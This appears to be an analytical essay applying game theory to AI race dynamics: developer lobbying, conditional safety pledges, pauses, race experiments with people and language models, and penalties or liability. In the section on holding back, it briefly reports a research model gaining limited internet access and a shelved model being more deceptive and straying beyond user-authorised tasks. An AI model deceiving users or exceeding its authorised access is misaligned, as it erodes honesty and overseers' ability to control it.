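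In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with almost nothing to replace the state laws. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued publicly against the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. A voluntary arrangement would not have bound OpenAI's rivals, which suggests that binding them was not its aim, although it may have asked only for what it thought the new administration would grant.

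A June 2026 draft bill came closer to a real test. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it. For three years, the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

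A developer in a deadlock should want to keep the freeze on state laws and remove the audits. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma should accept the audits, and might ask for stronger ones, so long as its rivals face them too. Lobbying on the audit clause would therefore be far better evidence of which game a developer is in than lobbying on the bill as a whole. However, the list of companies includes neither Meta nor any Chinese developer, so a company on it could fairly oppose the audits because they would burden it and spare a rival.

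Anthropic came closest to meeting this test. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company told Congress that month not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Google and Nvidia were among the companies lobbying for pre-emption of state rules. They and others met a dozen congressional aides who had flown to Austin on an industry-funded trip, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). Their support for pre-emption does not show what they would accept in its place.

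Even those who want strict rules may reject a particular bill. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. If a developer had opposed the draft for the safety group's reason, an observer who counted only support and opposition would have wrongly concluded that the developer was in a deadlock game, preferring a race to mutual restraint.

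Election spending is harder to explain as a disagreement over a bill's wording, because the money goes toward choosing who will write all the later bills. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. That November, Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, with amendments, in December. Meta set up its own super PAC for California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

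Leading the Future's backers say they want one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, and New York's law does leave foreign developers free to race outside its reach. But a campaign against the sponsor of a safety law also discourages other legislators from taking up the subject, including those who might write a good national law. If the donors were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would be acting against their own interests by scaring off the people most likely to bind their rivals. The spending is therefore stronger evidence of deadlock than the lobbying is, at least for the donors. An investor with shares in many AI companies may also profit from a race whoever wins, as a chipmaker may.

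OpenAI's preferences are harder to infer from the spending. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that in September 2026 the company's top strategist was promoting the state-by-state route as "reverse federalism" while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC that aimed to override the states. Brockman's funding may reflect only his own views. Or the company may resemble Washington in 1955, with senior people who rank the outcomes differently and no final decision on which ranking to follow.

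Anthropic's support for regulation has also aroused suspicion. In October 2026 a draft AI bill from the company leaked, and the backlash put the company on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). A company that drafts its own rule can choose obligations it already meets, so accepting a strict rule that someone else wrote is better evidence of wanting mutual restraint than proposing one.

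### What governments have turned down

The United States has been unenthusiastic about international agreements on AI, including ones that would have required very little of it. At the Paris summit in February 2025 it declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did Britain. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI.

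Neither refusal was a response to an offer of binding restraint. The Paris declaration had no inspectors or penalties, so a government in a prisoner's dilemma would have gained no protection by signing. Kratsios objected to who would be in control, and a government could reject a United Nations body but accept a treaty with China that each side verifies for itself. His words fit a deadlock and Eisenhower's kind of distrust equally well.

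China made its own offer in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal covered common rules and shared access to the technology, but did not limit the pace of development. A country that is behind gains from sharing whether or not it wants a slower race. So neither government has yet had to accept or refuse a verified halt, the choice that would distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock.

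### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers also write rules for themselves, and several have made those rules depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must publicly announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* notes that its measures will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

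In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise that had been in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since 2023, to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe.

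"We hold back unless you race" is the natural policy of a stag hunt player, and it also suits a prisoner's dilemma player in the repeated play that Oye described. A deadlock player needs the condition only as an excuse. The clauses are therefore weak evidence of a shared interest in restraint, because an excuse is easy to write.

The condition can also make a sincere promise fragile. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping comparable safeguards. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If one careless rival is enough to release the developer from its promise, the promise has a 41 per cent chance of lapsing, even though each rival is probably careful. An observer who saw the developer loosen its rules might conclude that it had wanted to race all along.

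A company that loosens a promise may have other reasons. Its lawyers may fear that customers or regulators will sue over a pledge it cannot keep, particularly now that California requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. Early pledges also set thresholds for dangers that nobody yet knew how to measure. If a developer tightened its safeguards in response to rivals tightening theirs, that would distinguish a sincere conditional promise from one loosened for these other reasons.

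### Holding back without a deal

In both the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, a player's worst outcome is to hold back alone. OpenAI nevertheless did so more than once in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

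No treaty or law required any of this, and no rival had to follow. In the simple form of either the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, a developer would have kept racing.

The games are inaccurate here because they offer only two moves. A developer can choose how long to stop and what to stop, and a short pause may save it more money than it costs. Suppose that each day of delay costs a company $30 million, and that continuing without a repair carries a 2 per cent chance of a $50 billion loss from lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. A 12-day pause that removed the danger would cost $360 million, so it would be worth making even if every rival kept going. A year-long pause would cost about $11 billion and would not be worth making alone. These figures are invented, but any company with something to lose from an accident will prefer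 a pause of some length to none.

The shelved release is even easier to explain. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. A company with no rivals might hold back such a product, just as a carmaker would hold back a car with faulty brakes. OpenAI still developed the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and released it in November.

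If OpenAI chose the pauses freely and expected its rivals to continue, then it preferred holding back alone to racing along with the others (S > P) for a pause of about two weeks. A developer that is holding back is normally no worse off if its rivals hold back too, so R is at least as high as S, and therefore higher than P. For a pause of that length, OpenAI was therefore playing chicken or harmony, not deadlock.

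The conclusion does not extend to a year-long pause, where the lost time may outweigh the benefit of the repairs. In the example, the company stops gaining from pausing alone after 33 days, and we cannot tell from its choice to stop for 12 days whether it would prefer that everyone stop for 365. To learn that, we would need to see how OpenAI responded if its main rivals offered to stop for a year under inspection, on condition that it stopped too.

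## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Outsiders can only guess what OpenAI lost through its pauses or expected to gain from them. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they know which game the players are in before anyone moves. They can then check whether people behave differently in a deadlock than in other games.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online race that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran with pairs of paid participants. Each participant played a company. In every round, both companies chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. They then saw each other's choices, positions, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent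 chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied got 50 each.

Choosing Unsafe carried a risk only at the end of the race. Only a company that had won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of its rounds faced a 20 per cent chance of a setback.

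The round payoffs follow Han's earlier model and form the deadlock already described, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Fernández Domingos and Han remark that two companies that always play Unsafe therefore do better than two that always play Safe, until the risk at the end is counted.

### Which game each group played

The supplement to the paper works out what a company can expect if it plays the same way in every round. With nine rounds on average and a maximum risk of m, the totals are:

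- R = 50 + 9 × 1 = 59
- P = (1 − m)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − m)
- T = (1 − m)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − m)
- S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

Mutual racing beats mutual restraint when 68(1 − m) is greater than 59, or when m is below about 13 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han derive this limit but do not sort their three groups by game, so the last column below is a new calculation from their totals.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
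|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

A prisoner's dilemma would need a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent, so no group played one. (The instructions wrongly told participants to expect ten rounds on average. With ten rounds the deadlock limit is 14 per cent, and each group is still in the same game.)

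The deadlock in the 10 per cent group is weak, because mutual racing is worth on average only 2.2 units (about 4 pence) more than mutual restraint. Mutual racing is also riskier, with a 90 per cent chance of about 68 units and a 10 per cent chance of nothing, whereas two companies that always play Safe are sure of roughly 59 each.

Many participants would probably have preferred the 59. Before the race, each of them chose one of six gambles, and the most common choice in the 10 per cent group was a certain 28 units. The next gamble on the list offered an even chance of 24 or 36, which is worth 2 units more on average. Someone who gives up 2 units to avoid such a mild gamble would be unlikely to accept a one in ten chance of losing everything to gain 2.2. For that person R is greater than P, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can therefore set the money payoffs in a laboratory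 race without fully controlling how participants rank the outcomes.

### The temptation of a single unsafe move

The totals above also leave out a tempting way to cheat, which is to play Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the race lasts exactly nine rounds, and one company cheats this way while its rival always plays Safe. The cheating company wins by half a step, and its risk of a setback is only 10 per cent because it played Unsafe in one of the nine rounds. It expects 0.9 × (100 + 2.4 + 8) = 99.4 units, and its rival gets 8.6. If both companies cheat this way, they tie and expect 54 each.

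The payoffs T = 99.4, R = 59, P = 54 and S = 8.6 make this choice a prisoner's dilemma. At the same level of risk, the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe is a stag hunt. So even if neither company would choose always Unsafe against a rival that is always Safe, they may still need someone to watch for small breaches.

Fernández Domingos and Han reach a related result by adding two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. It is then never an equilibrium for both companies to always play Safe, because either could gain by switching to another strategy. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to start with Safe and then copy each other's last move.

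Part of the reason is specific to the experiment. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a company that starts with Safe and then copies its rival ends half a step behind. It earns 16.6 units over nine rounds and keeps them, because a setback affects only the winner. The winner's expected earnings are only 11.8 units because it faces a 90 per cent risk of a setback. The catastrophes in Conitzer's model and the LessWrong essay harm both sides, so a developer in those models can't protect itself by coming second.

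### How people played

The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the predictions that people would play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that their appetite for risk, as measured by the gambles, would affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, where their revised model predicted a clearer difference.

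Unsafe play was about eight percentage points more common in that group. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of participants, but not in a regression that accounts for the pairing of participants and adjusts for traits such as nationality. The groups also differed in nationality and timing. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the group facing a 10 per cent risk and 23 per cent of the group facing a 60 per cent risk, and the 10 per cent group played months later.

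Even if the payoffs caused the whole difference, it would do little to help an observer identify the game from players' choices. Suppose an observer thinks a race is equally likely to be a deadlock, with the payoffs of the 10 per cent group, or a stag hunt, with those of the 60 per cent group. One Unsafe choice should raise the observer's probability of deadlock from 50 to only 53 per cent. In the two stag hunt groups, more than half of all choices were Unsafe, although a pair that always played Safe would have earned 59 units each and a pair that always raced would have expected 27.2 or 6.8 each, depending on the group.

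Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict Unsafe play, in analyses they had not planned. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. In one of their regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The size of this effect is uncertain. For a player who had just played Safe, the odds were about 1.9 times as high in the full regression (0.64 in log-odds), but only about 1.3 times as high (0.28) in the pre-registered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. The second estimate was just short of statistical significance.

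The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both companies had just played Safe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about a third higher for each additional step the player was behind. This estimate is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so none of these associations shows what caused a player to race.

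The responses to rivals are still relevant to the deadlock objection. Someone who simply prefers an all-out race has no need to wait for a rival to start it, so a player who copies the rival's choice of Safe or Unsafe looks more like one whom a careful rival could reassure. But the estimates pool all three groups, so we can't tell whether the people with deadlock payoffs copied their rivals less.

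### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe, with ten races at each level of risk. Percentages are rounded to whole numbers, and those for people again exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% (deadlock) | 60% (stag hunt) | 90% (stag hunt) |
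|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The two OpenAI models barely changed their choices as the risk rose, while the three Google models raced less. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22 and 33 per cent of the first five rounds respectively, compared with 56 per cent for people.

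Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe on nearly every decision at low risk and on almost none at high risk, a difference that its average hides. A player that raced in the 10 per cent condition and held back in the other two would average one third. That is also the best plan for two identical players who choose between always Safe and always Unsafe, because the 10 per cent condition is a deadlock and the other two are stag hunts. But Claude Opus 5 only played against itself, so these races don't show what it would do against a reckless rival.

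It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano's steady caution could come from working out the payoffs or from a bias towards the word "Safe", and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

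People also varied far more than any single model. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns in 760 sequences of play from people and models, and left about an eighth of the sequences unsorted. People showed all eleven patterns, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Sixty runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for sixty people, even if the averages match.

How often a model races also depends heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues told each model how willing the head of its company was to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with Unsafe play. A simulated race between models may thus mainly reflect the values written into the prompt, which makes it poor evidence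 of what the leaders of AI companies want.

### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. The payoff rule for these races makes deadlock more likely as companies join. With N companies and nine rounds, each expects 136/N − 9 if all play Safe and (1 − m) × 136/N if all play Unsafe. Everyone therefore prefers the race when

m < 9N/136.

The limit is 13 per cent for two companies, 20 per cent for three and 33 per cent for five. Precautions cost each company 9 units over the race however many rivals it has, but its share of the market and of the prize shrinks as rivals join, so it loses less in a setback. An industry with many companies could therefore be in a deadlock at a level of risk that two companies would agree to avoid.

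The models' behaviour did not follow this pattern. In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time, and GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the number of companies, because each combination of model, risk and number of companies had only ten races and the prompts grew longer with every added company.

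### Conciliatory first moves

If players copy one another, one side might be able to stop a race by holding back first. Plous tested this in 1987 with people who played either a prisoner's dilemma or the perceptual dilemma that his surveys had suggested. Some played against a strategy that matched their moves throughout, and others against one that cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched their moves.

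Matching alone kept the competition going in both games. The conciliatory opening drew significantly more cooperation from players in the perceptual dilemma than from those in the prisoner's dilemma, which fits the payoffs. In a perceptual dilemma, the main obstacle is a mistaken belief, and a rival that disarms first gives the player a reason to drop it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the rival will disarm can still gain by arming.

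One conciliatory move could change a developer's decision. In the earlier example, the developer that put the risk at 20 per cent would hold back if it thought its rival at least 37.5 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose it initially puts that likelihood at 20 per cent, and expects a conciliatory move from 80 per cent of rivals that want restraint and 20 per cent of those that don't. After seeing such a move, it should raise its estimate to 50 per cent, which is enough for it to hold back.

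Conciliatory gestures can also work in a true prisoner's dilemma. In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) had 80 people play a prisoner's dilemma, described to them as an arms race, against a simulated opponent. They cooperated more when the opponent took small conciliatory steps than when it played tit-for-tat, and the conciliatory strategy worked best when the opponent could also communicate. So a rival that responds to a gesture may be in either game.

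In the experiment in Yoder and Haynes (2020), *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, each player knew whether their own payoffs were those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but not which the other player had. They played twice, with different amounts at stake. In theory, the first round works best as a signal when its stakes are moderate. If the stakes are too low, a player who plans to cheat later loses little by cooperating at first. If they are too high, even a well-meaning player won't risk cooperating. Moderate stakes did work best, but players cooperated much less than the theory predicted, especially when they began with little trust. Even pairs who both had stag hunt payoffs often ended up competing.

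None of these three experiments gave any player deadlock payoffs, so they don't test how a player with those payoffs would respond to a gesture. Theory predicts that it would take the advantage and keep racing. It might also make a small gesture of its own if it hoped the other side would then hold back when more was at stake.

### A vote on the rule

All these experiments let people choose how to play, but none tested whether they would accept a rule that bound both sides. Fernández Domingos and Han's race could be used to test this by letting each pair vote, before the first round, on whether to make Safe compulsory for both companies. Players who cared only about their average earnings, and expected an all-out race otherwise, would vote for the rule in the 60 and 90 per cent groups, where it would raise their expected totals from 27.2 and 6.8 to 59. In the 10 per cent group they would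 vote against it, because it would lower their expected total by 2.2. If most people in that group voted for the rule anyway, dislike of risk or a sense of fairness would have mattered more to them than the extra earnings.

A vote like this would show whether people recognise a shared interest when they have one, and how often they refuse a rule when they have none. It could not show what payoffs an actual developer faces. Participants in a £2 race see the maximum risk on their screens, but Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei each have to estimate it, and they may disagree about whether their own race is more like the 10 per cent group's or the 60 per cent group's.

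## What enforcement, evidence and outside rules can change

A rule can restrain people who never agreed to it, although the deadlock objection is right that enforcement has no common bargain to protect in a deadlock. An experimenter could make Safe compulsory in a laboratory race even if the players voted against it, and governments often impose rules on companies that oppose them.

### Penalties and consent

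The developers in the earlier example put the risk of losing control at 1, 5 and 20 per cent, with victory worth 1 and a mutual halt worth 0. If an inspector detects all racing and imposes a fixed penalty on any developer that races, the penalty must exceed both the gain from racing against a restrained rival (T − R) and the gain from racing against a racing one (P − S) to make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

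| Judged risk | T − R | P − S | Penalty needed | Effect of replacing a mutual race with an enforced halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.74 | above 0.90 | −0.16 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 | above 0.71 | +0.21 |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0.60 | above 0.60 | +1.60 |

A penalty equal to the value of victory would stop all three developers from racing. The developer at 1 per cent, in a deadlock, needs a penalty only about a quarter larger than the one at 5 per cent, in a prisoner's dilemma. As in Matrices 1 and 2, enforcement can stop racing in either game, but only the developer in the prisoner's dilemma would vote for it, because by its own estimate it gains 0.21 when the race ends, while the developer in a deadlock loses 0.16.

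The lack of consent makes enforcement harder. A developer that wants the rule has reason to open its data centres and report its rivals' breaches, while one that opposes it has reason to hide its work, move abroad and lobby for repeal. If the inspector catches only half of all racing, the penalty for the developer at 1 per cent has to double to 1.80. The penalty also has to be imposed before the race ends. Courts may be unable to collect a fine from the owner of a superintelligence, so cutting off computing power is probably a more useful penalty.

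A penalty that is slightly too small has different effects in the two games. Between two developers at 5 per cent, a penalty of 0.6 removes the temptation to race alone but leaves the fear of being the only one to hold back. The game becomes a stag hunt, and assurance that the other will hold back can be enough for both to do so. A penalty of 0.8 between two developers at 1 per cent instead produces chicken, in which one races and the other holds back.

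Enforcement can also apply only to developers that accept it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares two kinds of sanction in Han's model of the race. Sanctions on everyone reduce unsafe work where it hurts the developers as a group, but also in the low-risk region where the developers all do better by working unsafely. Sanctions only on developers that have voluntarily committed to safety avoid this second effect, because a developer in a deadlock has no reason to commit. Such a scheme is attractive if only the developers' welfare matters, but it lets a deadlocked race continue, which is a serious defect if the race endangers anyone else.

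### Third parties

In Conitzer's model with r at 1/4, each of two developers gains 1/2 when both start. A bystander who suffers the same damage but gets none of the benefit loses 1/2. Two such bystanders together lose as much as the developers gain, and a whole population loses far more. So if both developers prefer the race, we can infer only that they expect it to be good for them.

Third parties may also gain from a race. If they value doom at −9, the race is justified for them only if the medicines and other benefits are worth at least about 0.09 at a 1 per cent risk of doom, rising to 2.25 at 20 per cent. These are the same thresholds as for two evenly matched developers. The harm to third parties is a reason to give them a say, but it doesn't settle what they would choose.

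Governments can act for them through liability, which makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing, each firm preferred the race at any annual risk below 2 per cent. If a firm also had to pay damages after a disaster, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent with damages equal to the firm's value under pacing, and to 0.2 per cent with damages nine times that value. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, which limits liability here as it does in Zuckerberg's argument from incentives.

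Another weakness of liability, which matters more for deadlock, is that it has the least effect on developers that are in a deadlock because they see little danger. Each developer multiplies the damages by its own estimate of the risk. Suppose the winner must pay damages if it loses control. To make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, the damages must exceed 6 for the developer that puts the risk at 20 per cent, 28.5 for the one at 5 per cent and 148.5 for the one at 1 per cent.

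A tax or fee charged before any harm occurs avoids this problem because it can reflect the government's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. A developer willing to pay can still race. Allowing this makes sense for damage that money can repair, but money cannot compensate anyone for extinction, so a licence or a prohibition fits that danger better. Regulators can also misjudge the risk, and they can favour the companies they know best. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. If so, the incumbents' payoff from restraint would rise, and some might drop their objections, but their customers would bear the cost.

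### When the players are states

A government can penalize companies in its territory, but no higher authority exists to penalize governments. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) point out in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that, without a "World Court", arms control treaties are only cheap talk, meaning promises that can be made or broken without penalty. National laws may also just move the problem. If each country decides for itself whether to allow a dangerous project, the country with the most favorable view of it is the most likely to allow it.

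States can still punish each other. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China through threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat doesn't need the target's consent, so it could restrain a state that prefers the race, but only if another state wants that restraint enough to make the threat. A state that put the risk at 20 per cent would gain 1.60 from ending a mutual race and might think the threat worth making, although the example leaves out the danger that it would lead to war. If both states were in a deadlock, neither would have a reason to threaten the other.

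### How one optimist can start a race

A developer that prefers the race can draw in others that dread it, as the developer at 1 per cent drew in the one at 20 per cent in Matrix 5. In this pair, enforcement has to bind only the developer at 1 per cent. Once the developer at 20 per cent is sure that a penalty has stopped its rival, it will hold back without facing a penalty itself.

The more developers there are, the more likely at least one is an optimist. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a group in which any member can carry out a project that affects everybody. Each member wants only what is good for all, but estimates the project's value with some random error. The project goes ahead if even one estimate is positive, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member's estimate.

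Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50 per cent in a group of four, 58 per cent in a group of five and 82 per cent in a group of ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, so a harmful AI project could go ahead even if every developer wanted the best for humanity. The model assumes that the errors are independent, but AI developers read the same papers and hire from one another, so ten of them probably behave more like a smaller group.

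Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of a group should correct for the unilateralist's curse. A developer about to go ahead should consider what it implies that all the others who could have done so decided not to. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate of the project's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Members can also defer to a majority vote, whatever they privately believe. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which involves combining genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for going ahead with the research.

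This remedy depends on goodwill. A developer that races for victory or a longer life, rather than for what it believes is everyone's good, has no reason to defer. The result also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote only among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. An AI vote limited to frontier developers would leave out every researcher who refused to build frontier AI, and so would favour the optimists.

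The curse also works in reverse when any single member can block a project. If a treaty to halt AI development needs every developer's signature, the developer with the lowest opinion of the halt can prevent it. No single developer has a veto if the treaty takes effect once most of the leading developers have signed, provided the signatories can safely hold back while the rest continue. Bostrom and colleagues also address the objection that much progress has come from mavericks who ignored the majority. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse is real even if past societies were so timid that it did some good.

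### When rivals don't know each other's preferences

So far each developer has known what its rival wants. If developers are unsure, even a small chance of facing a determined racer can start a race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two players choose at the same time whether to arm. Nearly all possible players have stag hunt payoffs, but a few prefer to arm whatever the other does. Some of the rest are nervous enough to arm against even that small risk. Their arming raises the risk for slightly calmer players, who arm as well, and so on. Under some conditions, this makes an arms race certain, however rare the determined players are.

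Under the LessWrong payoffs, for example, a developer that puts the risk above 10 per cent holds back if its rival is unlikely enough to race. The higher the developer's estimate of the risk, the more likely its rival can be to race before it stops holding back. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be any member of the following population.

| Judged risk | Share of developers | Chance of a racing rival it can tolerate | Share at lower judged risks, who race |
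|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 15% | any (races anyway) | none |
| 11% | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| 12% | 20% | 23% | 30% |
| 15% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% | 30% | 62.5% | 70% |

In every row below the first, the share of developers racing is larger than that row's group can tolerate, so the group races too. All of them end up racing, although 85 per cent would rather hold back together than race against a restrained rival. If the group at 5 per cent or less made up 10 per cent of the population instead of 15, with the difference added to the last row, the other developers would not have to race. Those at 11 per cent could tolerate a 10 per cent risk, and everyone with a higher tolerance could hold back as well. Changing the minds of 5 per cent of developers could therefore keep 90 per cent from racing.

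Baliga and Sjöström show that when determined racers are rare, talking can cut the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero, even though every player wants the other to disarm and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In their equilibrium, the most peaceful and most aggressive players both send a friendly message. Moderately tough players send a hostile one because they most want to know what the other side will do, and the hostile message removes the doubt. But talk is useless when both players are known to prefer arming whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock.

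Actions can be more convincing than words. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that players can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy players will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A developer in a deadlock gains nothing from mutual restraint, so it should be unwilling to risk much for it. But signals often failed in the experiment by Yoder and Haynes. When each player had only a one in three chance of having stag hunt payoffs, pairs in which both players had them still failed to cooperate fully in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes.

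Better monitoring doesn't always help either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. They call such a rival crazy, but a developer that sincerely believes the risk is zero would behave the same way. With little trust, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection can at first make matters worse because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is very fast.

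Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, repeats Baliga and Sjöström's game over many rounds and finds that even an aggressive state may hold back for fear of setting off an arms race. A larger share of unconditional pacifists makes cooperation less likely, because an aggressive state then has less to fear from arming. This gives an AI developer a reason to make its restraint conditional on its rival's, although doing so would not deter a rival in a deadlock.

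### What evidence can change

If the developer with the 1 per cent estimate raised it to 5 per cent, it would still race without enforcement, because racing alone would still be worth 0.50. But it would now welcome a penalty that also bound its rival. At 20 per cent it would no longer want to race alone, and a trustworthy assurance that its rival was holding back might be enough to make it hold back too. Evidence of danger therefore has to be quite strong to replace enforcement, but weaker evidence can make enforcement acceptable.

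The strength of evidence needed depends on how likely a developer already thinks catastrophe is. By Bayes' rule, the developer should multiply its odds of catastrophe by how many times likelier the evidence would be if racing led to a loss of control than if it didn't. Moving from 1 per cent to the deadlock limit of 2.7 per cent takes a factor of about 2.75, and moving from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, where the stag hunt begins, takes a factor of 11. A developer that starts at 0.1 per cent needs a factor of about 28 just to leave the deadlock, and no finite amount of evidence can move one that starts at exactly zero.

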